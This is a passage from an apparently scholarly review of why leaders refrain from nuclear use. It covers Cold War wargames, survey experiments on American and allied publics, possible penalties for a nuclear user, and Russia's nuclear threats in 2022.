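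## What do officials and voters choose in simulated crises?

American officials who played out crises in Cold War wargames usually decided against using nuclear weapons. They discussed the country's reputation in about a third of the games and precedent in only one. Ordinary Americans surveyed about hypothetical crises are more willing to use nuclear weapons, and those who refuse cite precedent far more often than reputation.

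Survey experiments let researchers give many people the same choice and change one fact at a time to see whether it changes their answers. The drawback of any simulation is that participants know nobody will die.

### Officials in wargames

In a political-military wargame, teams of officials play the governments in an invented crisis, decide what to do, and then explain their decisions to each other. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of games that senior American officials played during the Cold War in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). According to Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019), Pauly's sample has 26 games from 1958 to 1972, some against opponents with nuclear weapons and some against opponents without them.

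Many of the players knew the subject firsthand. McGeorge Bundy, for example, advised presidents in real crises where nuclear use was possible. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in games that Schelling developed a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, and during it he remarked on how realistic they had been. The records are also unusually full, because government secrecy covered weapons' capabilities more than the players' arguments.

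Players usually decided not to launch. Pauly searched their discussions for five kinds of reason, and a single game could contain several of them.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 | 5 |
| Little military utility | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

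These counts give Paul's account some support, since reputation came up almost as often as military utility. But reputation was never the only reason on record. If a team feared both a Soviet reply and the anger of allies, nobody can tell whether fear of the allies' anger alone would have stopped it. Ludvik makes this point against Pauly's study, and historians have the same difficulty with Truman's reasons in 1950. The single mention of precedent fits the Korean War documents, which contain little evidence of that concern.

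Ludvik also doubts that every game was a real test. POLEX I concerned a crisis in Poland, and Pauly's appendix describes it in only a few words. If the scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, no player would have felt tempted to use nuclear weapons. DETEX is more informative because its organizers tried to make small tactical weapons look attractive and safe to use. The players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

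Pauly classified the DETEX discussion as ambiguous, though Ludvik thinks it could count as a point about military utility. In EPSILON 72, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and nobody would promise that using one would not lead to escalation. Pauly counted this only as fear of retaliation. Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. Changing them could easily reverse the order of retaliation and utility, but would be unlikely to raise the count for precedent from one game to anywhere near eight.

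The low count for ethics is harder to interpret. Ludvik takes it as evidence against a nuclear taboo, because officials who found the bomb unthinkable should have said so. But *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the games that the RAND Corporation ran in the 1950s, describes players who took nuclear war seriously, many of whom had fled or lived through the Second World War. As its title suggests, people can make a moral choice without using moral words. Some of the eight mentions of reputation may therefore be moral objections expressed in other terms, as may some of the talk about allies in the archives.

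Strategists' written scenarios often end in nuclear use, unlike these games. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, examines why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. Officials in a wargame can account for that difficulty themselves, because they know which allies would object and who would have to explain the decision to Congress.

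Pauly's games are the closest researchers have come to hearing a president's advisers argue about nuclear use under time pressure. They are weaker evidence of what a president would do alone. They also come from years when the Soviet Union could retaliate for an American strike or help an ally that had suffered one, which probably explains why retaliation tops the list of reasons for restraint. Against an isolated opponent, that reason would mostly disappear, leaving utility and reputation.

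### Do officials care what voters want?

A leader who ordered a nuclear attack could lose support at home as well as abroad. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether officials take this into account by surveying sitting members of the British Parliament and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. Each participant read about several crises, and the researchers varied how much of the public favored a nuclear strike.

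In one simulated crisis, Iran had carried out a chemical attack, the kind of event behind Sagan's "commitment trap". Participants who read that the public favored a nuclear response were significantly more willing to endorse one and more likely to believe their own country would launch it. In another, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* reports that public support swayed British government officials in this case but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public backed them.

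Public opinion therefore seems to matter most when a leader is deciding whether to break the tradition, which is the decision Paul is concerned with. If most voters want a nuclear strike, the domestic part of R in the inequality set out earlier shrinks and could even become a reason to launch. Smetana and colleagues say public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear use.

The experiment shows that information about public opinion changes what officials say they would support. It does not measure how a prime minister would weigh a favorable poll against furious allies, and parliamentarians do not give the order to use nuclear weapons. In a real crisis, the leader would also try to shape public opinion, whereas the participants were given it as a fact.

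### A bomb laboratory in Syria

The best-known evidence on voters comes from Press and colleagues, who described to Americans a fictional al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Versions of the story differed in how much better the nuclear strike would work, and about 150 people read each one.

When the two strikes were equally effective, 19 percent preferred the nuclear one. That rose to 51 percent when the nuclear strike had an advantage, and to 69 percent when the advantage was larger. With groups of this size, chance could move each figure by six to eight points, which is too little to explain the rise.

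Most people disliked the nuclear option, since 81 percent avoided it when it offered no benefit. But comparing the groups suggests that a large enough advantage would win over about three in five of those who avoided it. The other 31 percent of respondents come closest to what Tannenwald means by a taboo, though some of them may also have been weighing pros and cons and would have needed a larger advantage to choose nuclear use. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and shows few signs of finding them unthinkable.

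The researchers also asked people who preferred the conventional strike to pick one reason from a fixed list. In the group with equally effective strikes, 35 percent of participants chose the conventional strike for fear of setting a precedent and 15 percent on moral grounds. Across all the groups, participants cited precedent more than eight times as often as reputation. Their fear was self-interested, because the precedent might later lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

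These voters reasoned much as a self-interested account of non-use would predict, but they cared more about precedent, while the officials in Pauly's games cared more about reputation. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers collected the reasons. Voters who worried about both could pick only one, and the list suggested precedent to people who might never have thought of it, while the officials had to raise it themselves. The officials' jobs also matter, because they deal with allied governments every week and would have to face them after a nuclear attack, whereas a voter is more likely to think about whether a bomb might one day fall on an American city.

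A later experiment by Sagan and Valentino helps with the problem of the list because it measured how arguments changed people's choices instead of asking for their reasons. The warning about precedent lowered support for nuclear use even after people had read counterarguments. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects, according to CISAC.

That does not necessarily mean people care little about morality. Sagan and Valentino think an argument's effect depends partly on whether people have already considered it. Almost everyone knows that nuclear weapons kill civilians horribly, so a reminder changes few minds. Fewer people may have considered what other countries would learn from an American attack. If so, precedent is a strong argument that voters don't think of unprompted, which would also fit its near absence from the wargames. It would restrain a president through public opinion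 only if somebody prominent made the case, as Newt Gingrich did in 1991.

### An Iranian city for 20,000 soldiers

In the Syrian story, the nuclear strike hit a terrorist laboratory. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) posed a much harder choice, modeled on Truman's in 1945. Iran attacks the United States after a dispute over sanctions, and the Americans expect to win the ground war that follows. The president can fight on and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

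*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of Americans backed the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people. Stanford News (2017) reported that an even larger share approved of conventional bombing meant to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and frighten Iran into surrender. The support for the nuclear strike therefore partly reflects attitudes toward killing civilians, since people who accept deliberately burning a city with conventional bombs have less reason to object to doing it with a nuclear one.

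Sagan and Valentino also gave some participants the option of a deal that would end the war but leave Ayatollah Khamenei as Iran's spiritual leader. Of these participants, 41.1 percent took the deal, but 40.3 percent still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians with a nuclear weapon (*When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks). Saving American soldiers cannot explain the choice to use the weapon, because the deal would have saved them too, and some people wanted total victory or revenge.

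The inequality leaves out revenge, since G counts only military gain. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reran the Iranian scenario with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024, suggests that revenge matters a good deal. The study scored people on eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Those who held five or more of the eight were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats preferred the strike that would kill 100,000. Among the most punitive people in each party, the figures were almost identical, at 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

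The researchers also varied how many Americans would die if the ground war went on. When the story mentioned no number, about one person in seven preferred the bomb. More than a fifth chose it to save 100 soldiers. When the story projected 40,000 American deaths, 50 percent preferred a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. The number of Iranian dead made little difference until the story projected at least 8,000 American deaths.

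Unlike in the 2017 study, no version produced a majority for killing 2 million people. The samples differed, and the questions may have too, which would matter because it is easier to approve of a strike that a president has ordered than to choose one. Support rose with the military gain in both the Syrian and the Iranian stories, so that pattern is clearer than the overall level of support.

The range of options also changed people's answers. Some participants first chose between the ground war and a bomb that would kill 2 million people, then learned of another target where a bomb would kill 100,000. Total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and 169 people who had wanted to continue the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Among participants who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed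 total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

A president would also choose from a list that other people had drawn up. An adviser who presented a terrible nuclear option first, then a less terrible one, might get approval for a strike that the president would have refused if it had been presented alone. Opponents of the neutron bomb worried that a less harmful weapon would be appealing in itself, whereas here the smaller strike attracted people who had just considered a much worse one.

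### Critics of the Iran study

The Iranian scenario was about as favorable to nuclear use as it could be. Participants were told that the bomb would shorten the war and, in the 2024 version, that it would prevent any further American losses. No real president could be sure of either. The basic story also didn't mention how allies would react or whether other countries might copy the attack, so participants who cared about reputation or precedent had to raise those concerns on their own. In 2024, about 70 percent of all choices were for continuing the ground war. Some participants wrote that a nuclear attack would turn the world against the United States and license other countries to use the weapon. Many others said that killing civilians was wrong.

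Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery mounted the main challenge to Sagan and Valentino's reading. According to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), Carpenter and Montgomery's 2020 article argued that the norm against killing civilians underlies the nuclear taboo. Experiments by Carpenter and her colleagues also suggested that reminding people of the law can change how many support a strike. In the title of a later article with Alexandria Nylen, Carpenter and Montgomery asked how survey experiments "prime Americans for war crimes".

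This objection works well against the claim that most Americans would accept a nuclear attack on a city regardless of what else they heard. A survey that presents only two terrible choices, and never mentions that one is probably illegal, makes both seem respectable. In a real crisis, lawyers, generals and newspapers would dispute that. But the public would hear from others too, and Sagan and Valentino later found in an experiment that legal and moral arguments moved opinion less than the argument from precedent. The critics have done more to show that the level of support is unstable than that it is low.

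Support for nuclear strikes also coexists with support for abolishing the weapons. Sukin and colleagues cite a survey in which 65 percent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear arms through an international treaty. Their own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries found that people commonly favored both deterrence and disarmament. A person can consistently want a world without nuclear weapons and want their own side to use them in a desperate war, so a poll about nuclear weapons in general is a poor guide to how voters would react to a particular strike.

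Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked similar questions in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States, and Allison and colleagues cite that work as evidence that other publics share American attitudes to some extent. Schwartz (2024) studied how the public reacts when a foreign country uses nuclear weapons, which bears on whether allies would punish a user. Smetana and Onderco found in *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed about the same after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Like the American surveys, all of these are limited because they record what people say about a war they are not fighting.

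### Which weapons do people object to?

The Syrian and Iranian stories gave people few options besides a nuclear strike. Allison and colleagues gave 1,046 Americans a wider choice in January 2023. In their scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States could strike a Chinese or Russian factory that was making weapons for warships there. Each person judged ten pairs of possible strikes.

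This conjoint experiment varied several features of each option at random. Every strike used one of six weapons, had either a 65 or a 95 percent chance of success, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. Because any weapon could be paired with any death toll, the researchers could separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of the deaths it causes. People rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

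| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapon | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "Massive" instead of "some" deaths | −0.57 |
| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |

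Allison and colleagues estimate that switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" did, although they describe casualties as the strongest influence on people's judgments. When they allowed the effect of deaths to differ between weapons, a conventional strike that killed a massive number of people rated about 2.2 out of 5, while a nuclear strike that killed only some rated about 1.8. These results support Schelling's claim that people would object to a nuclear weapon of any size.

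The result gives less support to the idea of a line around nuclear weapons alone. Approval fell sharply between cluster munitions and chemical weapons, then only slightly further for nuclear weapons. These Americans seem to draw their line around weapons of mass destruction as a group. That could weaken the special status of nuclear weapons, because armies have used chemical weapons since 1945, but the aversion to each kind of weapon could also reinforce the aversion to the others.

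When a nuclear strike had a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one had 65 percent, 76 percent of participants chose the non-nuclear strike. In the Syrian experiment, a nuclear advantage had been enough for a majority to favor a nuclear strike. Several differences could explain this. China and Russia, unlike al-Qaeda, can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A weapons factory is also a less alarming target than a terrorist bomb laboratory. Finally, the wider list of options gave participants a reasonable chance of success without a nuclear strike.

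The availability of alternatives may also explain an apparent conflict with the 2024 Iranian survey. A lower death toll made a nuclear strike more acceptable in the Iranian scenario, where the only alternative was a long ground war. It had little effect on support for nuclear strikes on the factory, where other weapons could achieve the same result. Good conventional options thus restrain voters as well as commanders, which supports the earlier argument that conventional forces make the tradition easier to maintain.

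Allison and colleagues argue that people dislike certain weapons mainly because of moral norms. To check whether fear of retaliation could explain the dislike instead, they asked people how likely a serious counterattack was. The answers hardly differed between weapons, with 87.1 percent expecting one after a conventional strike and 87.6 percent after a chemical strike. But the researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, and people may reasonably fear a nuclear reply more than a conventional one.

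They also left out precedent and reputation, so the experiment cannot distinguish Paul's account from Tannenwald's. A person who thinks nuclear weapons are evil and a person who fears that others will copy the attack would both rate a nuclear strike lower, even if it killed few people and was sure to work. In the Syrian experiment, people who rejected an equally effective nuclear strike picked precedent more than twice as often as morality. Goddard and Larkin complain that researchers force non-use into a choice between calculation and norms. Their complaint applies here because fear of precedent, like a moral rule, concerns nuclear weapons as a category.

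### Would a president choose like a voter?

Presidents and their advisers know more about nuclear weapons than most voters, and the evidence suggests that this knowledge makes people more cautious. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public and on a sample of US military officers and strategists. The professionals were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about the weapons, or cared more about the issue, behaved more like the professionals. Pauly found a similar gap in games from the 1960s, when Stanford undergraduates were much less cautious than officials who played similar games. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also report substantial differences between British parliamentarians and citizens.

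Surveys of voters are a poor guide to a president's own preferences. They are mainly useful for estimating how much opposition a president would face at home, which seems to be little, at least at first, if a nuclear strike promised to save many American lives. When voters are indifferent or enthusiastic, restraint has to come from allies, advisers and the president's own judgment. The experiment on parliamentarians and officials suggests that such voters may even weaken that restraint. Logan's finding that people who care about nuclear weapons are less willing to use them is somewhat reassuring, since a crisis would make everyone care about the issue. But it is unclear whether people would learn enough in a few days to change their minds.

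Current and former American military personnel are divided over whether they would obey an order to use nuclear weapons on a city. In June 2025, during Israeli and then American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities, Carpenter's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel. Asked about an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse, and the rest gave other answers, such as asking for more information or resigning (UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded*). The share who wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points as the bombing went on.

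Carpenter thinks the nuclear taboo may be growing stronger. The figures are consistent with that view, but also with a loss of trust in one president during one crisis. Only 21 percent of the sample said that nuclear weapons should never be used, and refusing an imaginary order has no consequences.

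## Would allies and other states make a nuclear user pay?

In surveys in the United States and India, people approved of a nuclear strike by a friendly country about as often as one by their own government. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders hold back for fear of losing friendly countries' support. Governments could still punish a nuclear user, but few could seriously harm a great power, and most of those would also hurt themselves by doing so.

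American officials expected a much harsher reaction. Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said that answering a new Soviet blockade of Berlin with nuclear weapons "would surely cost us our allies". General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea and later led the army, feared that using nuclear weapons would leave the United States "friendless and isolated in a hostile world". In 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson and colleagues studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam for the US government. They predicted that nearly every Asian country except Thailand and Laos would condemn it, and that Japan might abrogate its treaty obligations. The political scientist Joshua Schwartz collected these forecasts and tested the assumption that other states would react so harshly.

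### Schwartz's four experiments

In the American survey experiments about a terrorist laboratory and a war with Iran, the United States was always the attacker. In 2021 Schwartz adapted both scenarios and varied which country used nuclear weapons.

In the laboratory story, a government has used a nuclear weapon to destroy an underground Islamic State site that was working on atomic weapons, accidentally killing 1,000 civilians and injuring 1,200. About 800 Americans read a version in which the attacker was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan, and more than 650 Indians read one in which it was India, the United States or Pakistan. About 900 more Americans read about an American or a Russian strike, with either a nuclear or a conventional weapon.

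In the harsher Iranian story, the war has already destroyed Iran's nuclear sites and air force, but Iran will not surrender. Either the United States or Israel is considering deliberately killing about 100,000 civilians in a nuclear attack on a city. About 900 Americans took part in the study.

| Participants | Strike | Share who approved, by attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, June | Nuclear, laboratory | United States 53.8%, France 54.3%, Pakistan about 44%, Russia about 40% |
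| Americans, July | Nuclear, Iranian city | United States 53.7%, Israel 48.9% |
| Indians, September | Nuclear, laboratory | India 55.7%, United States 54.5%, Pakistan over a third |
| Americans, December | Nuclear, laboratory | United States 62.9%, Russia about 47% |
| Americans, December | Conventional, laboratory | United States 72.8%, Russia about 49% |

The approximate figures for Americans follow from the gaps Schwartz reports. The Indian figure for Pakistan comes from his interview with Hazelton, in *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. None of the differences between participants' views of a strike by their own country and one by a friendly country was statistically significant. This surprised Schwartz, who had recorded a prediction beforehand that people would judge an ally's strike more harshly than their own government's.

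He explains the result with virtuous violence theory, the idea that people see violence as moral when it protects a group they belong to. Americans seem to count France and Israel as part of their group, and Indians seem to count the United States. Approval was closely related to moral judgment. In the first experiment, 89 percent of those who thought the strike ethical approved of it, against 17 percent of those who thought it unethical.

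People might dislike any Russian attack, so the December experiment helps to isolate the penalty for using a nuclear weapon by comparing nuclear attacks with conventional ones. The United States lost about ten points of approval for using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one, while Russia lost only about two. The sample was too small to show that these penalties differ. Still, there is little sign that Russia would have gained much goodwill among Americans by using a conventional weapon instead. In the inequality set out earlier, R should include only the standing that a state would lose by a nuclear attack but not by a conventional one.

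These results are strong evidence against the idea that people everywhere find nuclear use unthinkable, but weaker evidence that allies would stand by a nuclear user. Only about 200 people read each version of the first story, so the experiment could have missed a real gap of up to nine points between France and the United States. Approval of an American strike on the laboratory was nine points higher in December than in June. The Iranian story also varied the leader's sex, and the differences between the United States and Israel were larger when the leaders were women.

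The laboratory story also gave people a reason to be grateful, since the attacker had removed a terrorist threat that could have reached their own country. Schwartz asked participants to rate the strike, but not whether they wanted to impose sanctions, close bases or end an alliance. About 45 percent of Americans did not approve of the French strike. A minority that large could cause trouble for a government that wanted to overlook the strike.

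Perhaps the most important limit is that both countries he surveyed have their own nuclear weapons. Dulles and Ridgway's forecasts were about allies that depended on the United States, such as Germany and Japan, and he surveyed nobody in those countries.

### Reputation and precedent

Fear of angering allies is central to Paul's explanation, but leaders have less to fear if friendly publics would tolerate a nuclear attack. They would still risk setting a precedent, because other states could copy the attack even if allies weren't angry. Approval abroad would probably make copying more likely, since it would suggest that the next user could also get away with it.

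Tolerance by allies would mostly weaken the restraint on leaders who care least about the long run. In the earlier illustration, the losses of standing, allies and influence (R, A and P) added up to 35, and the precedent cost was 60 for the patient leader and 15 for the impatient one. Suppose that tolerant allies cut the 35 to 20 but that their tolerance raised the precedent cost by a quarter. The patient leader would still need a military gain above 95, because the two changes cancel out. The impatient leader's threshold would fall from 50 to about 39.

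### Publics under American protection

The closest evidence on allied countries is mixed. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022) showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Few people in any country wanted a nuclear reply. Support rose but remained limited when North Korea had used a nuclear weapon first. If Japanese and South Koreans are this reluctant about a strike in defense of an ally, they would probably be no more supportive of one that served only American purposes. The Belfer Center at Harvard, announcing a seminar on the study, warned that differences between American and allied opinion about retaliation could make it harder for governments to coordinate in a nuclear crisis.

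Sukin and colleagues found far more tolerance when they surveyed people in 24 countries in June 2023. Overall, 53 percent approved of the United States using nuclear weapons after a purely conventional attack on one of its allies. When the attack was nuclear, a majority approved in every country where the researchers asked. Japanese participants were asked about an attack on Japan itself, and 77 percent approved of American nuclear use after a nuclear attack and 59 percent after a conventional one.

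Differences in method may explain much of the conflicting results on Japan. In one study people read an alert about a specific attack, and in the other they answered a single question that offered no alternative to a nuclear response. The 2023 survey also took place during Russia's war in Ukraine, when nuclear threats were in the news. Neither study covers the case that matters most for the tradition of non-use, a nuclear strike on a country that has no nuclear weapons and has not attacked an ally.

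Moral objections in the 2023 survey were strongest in several countries whose cooperation Washington needs. The share who strongly disagreed that nuclear use can be morally justified was 62 percent in Italy, 61 percent in Germany and 57 percent in Japan. It was 38 percent in the United States and 25 percent in India, the two countries where Schwartz ran his experiments, so he may have surveyed publics unusually tolerant of nuclear use. But Sukin and colleagues found that many people who opposed nuclear use in principle supported it once they imagined an ally under attack.

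Countries outside the American alliances also differ in how strongly they oppose nuclear use. Mexico, Nigeria and Indonesia have all ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but 61 percent of respondents in Mexico strongly rejected the idea that nuclear use can be moral, compared with 27 percent in Nigeria and 26 percent in Indonesia. Their diplomats would probably condemn a nuclear attack more firmly than their citizens would.

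*East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024), a study of countries in Asia aligned with the United States, describes a "nuclear anxiety" among their publics that includes worry about unwanted American nuclear use. After an American strike elsewhere, an ally with that worry might ask for a veto over weapons based on its territory, as Attlee asked for a say in 1950. It might do so well before it considered leaving the alliance.

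### Would a nuclear user's own citizens punish it?

Russian opinion matters here mainly because the Kremlin might lose support at home if it used nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, argued that fear of losing broad support in Russian society would keep Moscow from breaking the nuclear taboo. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Russians Oppose Using Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* gives his argument some support. It found that 69 percent of Russians thought a tactical nuclear strike in the war would never be justified, and another 23 percent would accept one only if the other side used nuclear weapons first. Only 3 percent called it justified outright, though about three-quarters supported the war.

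The Kyiv Independent's *More and more Russians think a nuclear strike on Ukraine is justified* describes later polling in which approval rose, especially among older people who got their news from state media. The pattern may partly reflect age, but it suggests that a government that controls television could reduce the domestic penalty for a nuclear strike before ordering one.

### Do states lose standing when they break their word?

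A nuclear attack on a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would usually break a promise as well as shock people. Research on broken promises of peace gives indirect evidence of the consequences the attacker would face for breaking that promise.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 Americans to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup broke an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Reading about the broken commitment lowered the share who thought they could believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the fall was 5 points, which was not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale detected a small loss.

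Participants therefore forgave an ally more easily than a rival, as in Schwartz's experiments. Takei cites a similar pattern from wartime Afghanistan, where violence by foreign forces greatly reduced support for those forces, but violence by the Taliban hardly affected support for the Taliban. The researchers who found this pattern called it a "home team discount".

The broken promise did not significantly reduce Americans' willingness to work with either government on shared problems. People may stop believing a state without wanting to punish it, and their disbelief can harm it even if nobody organizes a penalty. A nuclear user that promised afterwards to spare its neighbors would find it harder to persuade them, and some might arm themselves. But a nuclear attack is so much worse than a military buildup that we can infer little from the size of these effects about how far trust would fall.

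### Who could punish a great power?

Economic sanctions are the most obvious penalty. The UN Security Council can order every member state to impose them, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such an order, even one against itself. If one did, other governments would have to act voluntarily. Sanctions by the nuclear user's largest trading partners would hurt it most, but those partners would also lose the most by imposing them. Each government would have some reason to wait for others to act.

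The United States would be especially hard to sanction because so many foreign banks and companies depend on dollars and on access to American markets. The European Union, China and Japan together could do it great harm, but the European Union and Japan rely on American protection to some degree. Smaller nuclear states such as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed, because each depends heavily on one or two larger countries for arms, aid or trade.

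Sanctions may also end before they have done much damage. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A nuclear attack would cause far more anger than a test, but other states would still want to restore useful relations. A leader who expected this would see the loss as temporary.

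Losing bases would hurt the United States more than any other nuclear power, since it fights far from home and relies on airfields and ports in other countries. Host governments could refuse within hours to let American aircraft take off or fly over their territory. Countries have refused access over conventional wars. In 2003 the Turkish parliament rejected a government-backed plan to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. The United States had to change its plans but still invaded.

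An ally is much less likely to end the alliance altogether. A Japan that expelled American forces would face China and North Korea on its own, just after seeing a nuclear weapon used in war. It would be more likely to restrict what the United States could do from Japanese soil, or to start considering its own bomb. Russia and China have few foreign bases to lose, so this penalty is small for them.

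States can isolate a nuclear user diplomatically with little effort, and even the smallest can take part. Governments could condemn the user in the UN General Assembly, recall ambassadors, cancel summits and vote against it in international bodies. A great power can withstand much of this, but it matters more to a government competing for influence among those same countries. Paul thought nuclear use would have damaged the superpowers when they were competing in this way. The attacker would also defend its actions, perhaps by claiming self-defense or arguing that its weapon was too small for the tradition of non-use to cover, and friendly governments could use that as an excuse not to join in.

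States can start nuclear programs without coordinating with each other, and the Security Council cannot easily block a secret one. Public support for such programs is already considerable. Sukin and colleagues found that majorities favored their own country building the bomb in Egypt (85 percent), Saudi Arabia (79), South Korea (69), Turkey (66), Indonesia (62), Taiwan (60) and Nigeria (56). GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found opinion more evenly split across 27 non-nuclear countries, with 36 percent in favor and 37 percent against.

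People gave those answers without imagining that a nuclear weapon had just been used, so the polls do not show how many more would want the bomb afterwards. Public support also does not lead directly to a weapons program. Pacific Forum's *Extended Deterrence and Allied Proliferation in the Indo-Pacific* reports South Korean support of more than 75 percent in recent polls, but political elites have been more divided and South Korea has not built a weapon. The same article reports that signs of American abandonment, such as a troop withdrawal, could change elite views. An American strike that defended South Korea might reassure its leaders, whereas a Chinese strike on a neighbor would almost certainly frighten them. The risk of proliferation therefore depends on who used the weapon and whom it hit.

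A rival great power could also fight back with conventional weapons. The Kyiv Independent reports that Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said the United States had threatened to destroy Russian positions in Ukraine if Russia used a nuclear weapon there. He said China and India had also warned Moscow. Only a state with very strong forces could credibly threaten Russia this way, and carrying out the threat would risk a wider nuclear war. No country could plausibly make the same threat against the United States.

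### Surveys and governments

Officials, rather than voters, impose sanctions and close bases. If foreign officials are as reluctant to use nuclear weapons as the American professionals Logan studied, surveys of voters understate the reaction a nuclear user would face. An ally's ministers would also worry about fallout, escalation and their own country becoming a target, and none of Schwartz's stories mentioned these risks.

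Schwartz replies by citing Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experiments on both elites and the public, in which the two groups responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. The findings are compatible, because officials may start out more opposed to nuclear use than voters but still judge an ally's strike no more harshly than their own government's. In that case, foreign ministers would object to an ally's nuclear attack for much the same reasons as one by their own government, and the same military arguments could persuade them to accept it.

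An experiment by Smetana and colleagues on parliamentarians and government employees suggests that public opinion also constrains officials. An allied government would find it harder to punish a nuclear user if half its voters approved of the attack. Rival governments would not have this problem, but they usually have less to withdraw because they already trade little with the user.

### The punishment leaders expect

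A survey of Americans in 2021 cannot show how West Germans would have reacted in the 1950s, so Dulles and Ridgway may have been right about the allies. Even if they were wrong, a mistaken fear of punishment still restrains leaders, and theirs helped to shape American decisions. Schwartz also cites interviews by Debak Das showing that Indian policymakers worried about international reactions during the 1999 Kargil War with Pakistan.

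Restraint that depends on a mistaken belief can disappear when people learn the truth. Schwartz notes that policymakers who saw evidence of milder foreign reactions might revise their beliefs, and he suggests testing whether this would change their own willingness to use nuclear weapons. The test is worth doing, but if it found that they became more willing, publicizing the research would weaken the tradition. The effect is likely to be small, because most leaders probably trust their diplomats more than a survey experiment.

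Leaders would learn far more from an actual nuclear attack. If allies kept their bases open and trade soon recovered, every later leader would know that the penalty was lighter than Dulles had feared. Quester's case for united punishment therefore applies even to governments that the attack did not harm. Those governments also have reason to promise punishment in advance, because a public promise would make backing out more embarrassing.

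## Did expected reputational costs restrain Russia in Ukraine?

Fear of losing China's and India's goodwill probably helped keep Russia from using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but the public evidence cannot show how much it mattered. Russia had other reasons to hold back, and it may never have meant to use a nuclear weapon.

The war is still the hardest recent test of the tradition. In most of the Cold War cases, leaders could expect only a modest military gain from using nuclear weapons. But in autumn 2022 Russia was losing ground to a neighbor without nuclear weapons, in a war that its president had started and had strong reasons not to lose.

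### The crisis of autumn 2022

When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes an almost universal pushback. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order. In August, under pressure at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia stressed that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a threat to the state's existence.

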